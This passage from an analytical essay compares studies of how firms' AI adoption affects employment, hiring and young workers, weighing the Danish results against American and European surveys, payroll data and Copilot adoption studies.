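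Their test could easily miss a firm that stops hiring. They used the logarithm of monthly advertisements, which raises the same problem as the logarithm of quarterly hires in the June slides. The data contain 7.3 million monthly observations for 1.05 million firms, or about 7 of the 27 months per firm, so firms probably drop out in months when they advertise nothing. A firm that leaves a post empty and stops advertising would then be missing from the data instead of counting as a decline.

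### What managers report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI at their own firms. The surveys ran from November 2025 to January 2026, three of them through central banks. In the American and British panels, recruiters confirmed each participant's position by telephone and nobody was paid, so people had little reason to pose as executives.

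Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firms in the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. According to the NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 60% still expected no effect, and only about 5% expected a reduction of more than 5%. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

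These answers conflict with the Danish results less than they seem to. The executives represent all kinds of firms, whereas the Danish gap concerns early adopters. If 15% of firms adopted early and AI changed employment at half of them, 92.5% of all firms could truthfully report no effect. A forecast of 0.7% is small, but the Danish shortfall is also small when spread over the whole workforce, at most 0.45% in the earlier calculation.

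Studies in other countries conflict with the Danish one mainly on firm size. In Denmark, the small adopters were the ones that fell behind, but Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at large firms expected bigger job losses than those at small ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies expected to cut more routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected to add more technical jobs.

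### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study in August 2026 with payroll data up to June, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 89/110). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The 16% in the 2025 version of the study came from a regression that also adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

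Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs were not leaving more often than others. Base pay did not diverge. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work, young people's employment held steady or grew.

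Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall, in large part because of differences in education. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference was about 9 points among occupations with similar shares of graduates. A weak market for graduates could account for about half of the decline, although AI may itself be one reason that market is weak. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, which fits the unemployment records that Frank and colleagues studied. The shortfall is also larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys.

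Most studies show no clear decline for exposed workers as a whole. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that American job advertisements show little sign of a distinct fall in demand for exposed occupations. In *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, Major (2026), who works at Australia's central bank, finds little disruption in Australia so far but tentative signs of weaker outcomes in exposed occupations, particularly for younger workers. Major also warns that comparing occupations can hide an effect that is spread across all of them.

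Finding no clear decline may say little if people still use AI for only a small part of their work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a loss such results leave possible. Employed Americans spent about 4–6% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving about 1.4–2.2%. In simplified notation, Meng and Chen assume that

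Δ ln *L* = −*q* × *h*

where *L* is employment in an occupation, *h* is the share of working time its workers spend using AI, and *q* is how strongly employment responds. An hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours of work. If employers turned the whole saving into fewer jobs, *q* would be 0.36.

In one of the two re-estimated comparisons, the data ruled out only values above 0.39. For an occupation whose workers spend 10% of their time using AI, this allows a fall in employment of up to 3.9%. Turning every saved hour into fewer jobs would lower employment by about 3.6%, so the result is compatible with employers having converted all the saved time into job losses, or none of it. The calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure, which nobody has confirmed.

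Meng and Chen are also cautious about the declines among young workers because similar relative declines occurred during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. They cite Tucker's study of US government records, which found a 12.4% decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies of firms with the Danish one.

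| Study | Sign that a firm uses AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | Answer to a compulsory survey | The firm's own trend, then firms in the same industry without AI | Employment 11% lower by late 2025 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Survey answer, predicted from American peers | Firms whose American peers use AI less | No loss of employment |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisement for someone to introduce generative AI | Firms without such an advertisement | Junior employment 9% lower after six quarters |
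| Rice and Guerrini | Statements in earnings calls | Matched listed firms | Employment growth 0.7 points a year lower since ChatGPT |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments to AI vendors | Later adopters with similar AI spending | Employment 10% higher at heavy spenders, unchanged at others |
| Liu and Webber | Advertisements that ask for AI skills | The same firm at other times | Number of job advertisements almost unchanged |
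| Raymond and Dillon | Licences for Copilot | Firms with later contract reviews | Technical hiring 29% lower, technical staff unchanged |

Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that AI datasets capture different things, such as inventing AI or using it, and can therefore lead to different conclusions. Job advertisements mostly identify large firms as adopters. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, adopters made up 3.7% of firms but 17.3% of employment, making them almost five times as large as the average firm. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that 1% of hiring firms had placed almost 90% of AI-related advertisements in 2025. A ten-person accounting office with a chatbot subscription would be an adopter in the Danish survey but a comparison firm in a study based on advertisements. If AI reduced hiring at such offices, this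 would appear in the study as weak growth among firms without AI.

Survey estimates of AI adoption depend partly on what the survey asks. About 35–40% of American workers said they used AI at work when only 5–7% of firms did, and the San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the difference to measurement. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm that used AI only in marketing could have answered no. About 10% of firms said yes to that question, compared with 18% after the bureau began asking about any business function.

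The kind of AI matters too. American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s grew faster in both sales and employment, according to research that Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise. Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to replace labour only after ChatGPT was released. They estimate that AI reduced annual employment growth by 0.3 percentage points before the release and by 0.7 points afterwards, and only the later estimate is statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is about 0.35 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 if they are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

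Some studies also end too early to cover 2025, when nearly half of the Danish gap opened. The European study appeared in January 2026, before most firms had filed accounts for 2025. It also relies on company accounts, which were too imprecise to show the gap in Denmark. Its larger sample makes its estimates more precise, but using only the part of adoption predicted from American peers makes them less precise. Its finding of no job losses is therefore weak evidence against a gap of 6% after two years.

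The choice of comparison may affect the results most. Technical hiring in the United States boomed in 2021 and began to fall in March 2022, ten months before firms could buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon found that the firms that later adopted it had hired more during the boom and slowed their hiring more afterwards. They then ran two simpler comparisons on the same firms to see how much the results differed from those based on contract reviews.

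| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm before and after it adopted Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms with early and late contract reviews | −29% | No measurable change |

One economist could use the simpler comparisons to report that AI reduces hiring, and another could use them to report that it creates jobs. Hiring fell partly because the boom had ended, and staff numbers were higher because the people hired during the boom still worked there. This may also be why another study of Copilot, cited in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), linked adoption to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

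These figures are further evidence that the Danish adopters were returning to normal growth. The American adopters would probably have fallen below a trend fitted to 2021 and 2022 even without AI. But the American adopters were very large firms. If the same boom had distorted the Danish trends, large Danish adopters would probably have fallen behind too, and they did not.

Measuring firms against their own trends would also shrink the gains that Kharazian and colleagues found. Over the first two years, heavy spenders gained an average of about 12 log points compared with firms that never adopted AI, and light spenders gained about 6. But before adoption, the typical heavy spender was already growing by 8.9% a year and the typical light spender by 5.4%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. The average gains describe firms about a year after adoption, so one year of that faster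 growth would account for roughly 7 of the 12 points and 4 of the 6. That leaves heavy spenders about 5 points above trend and light spenders about 2. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the method alone doesn't explain why small American adopters grew while small Danish ones fell behind. The kinds of firms probably differ too, since the American gains were significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies.

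### Where the Danish result agrees and where it stands apart

The findings are most consistent on hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger, Raymond and Dillon, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used different data and different signs of AI use, but all found that firms hired fewer people and did not dismiss more. The Danish decline among young workers and the absence of a visible fall in total employment also fit the American results.

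The results for large firms are also similar, in that adopters changed the mix of workers they employed more than the total number. At large Danish adopters, employment moved out of exposed occupations while total employment stayed on trend. The American adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, which were mostly large, employed fewer juniors while senior employment kept growing. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced hiring of junior software engineers by about 40% but did not change hiring of experienced ones.

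None of these foreign studies found anything like the 15% shortfall in total employment at small Danish adopters. Most of them could hardly have detected one, because earnings calls cover only listed companies, job advertisements rarely show whether a small firm uses AI, and the American payroll data group workers by occupation, not by whether their employer uses AI. Kharazian and colleagues did observe small adopters directly and found growth, but many of their firms were venture-backed or in technology, and a Danish architect's office or wholesaler may use the same tools for different reasons.
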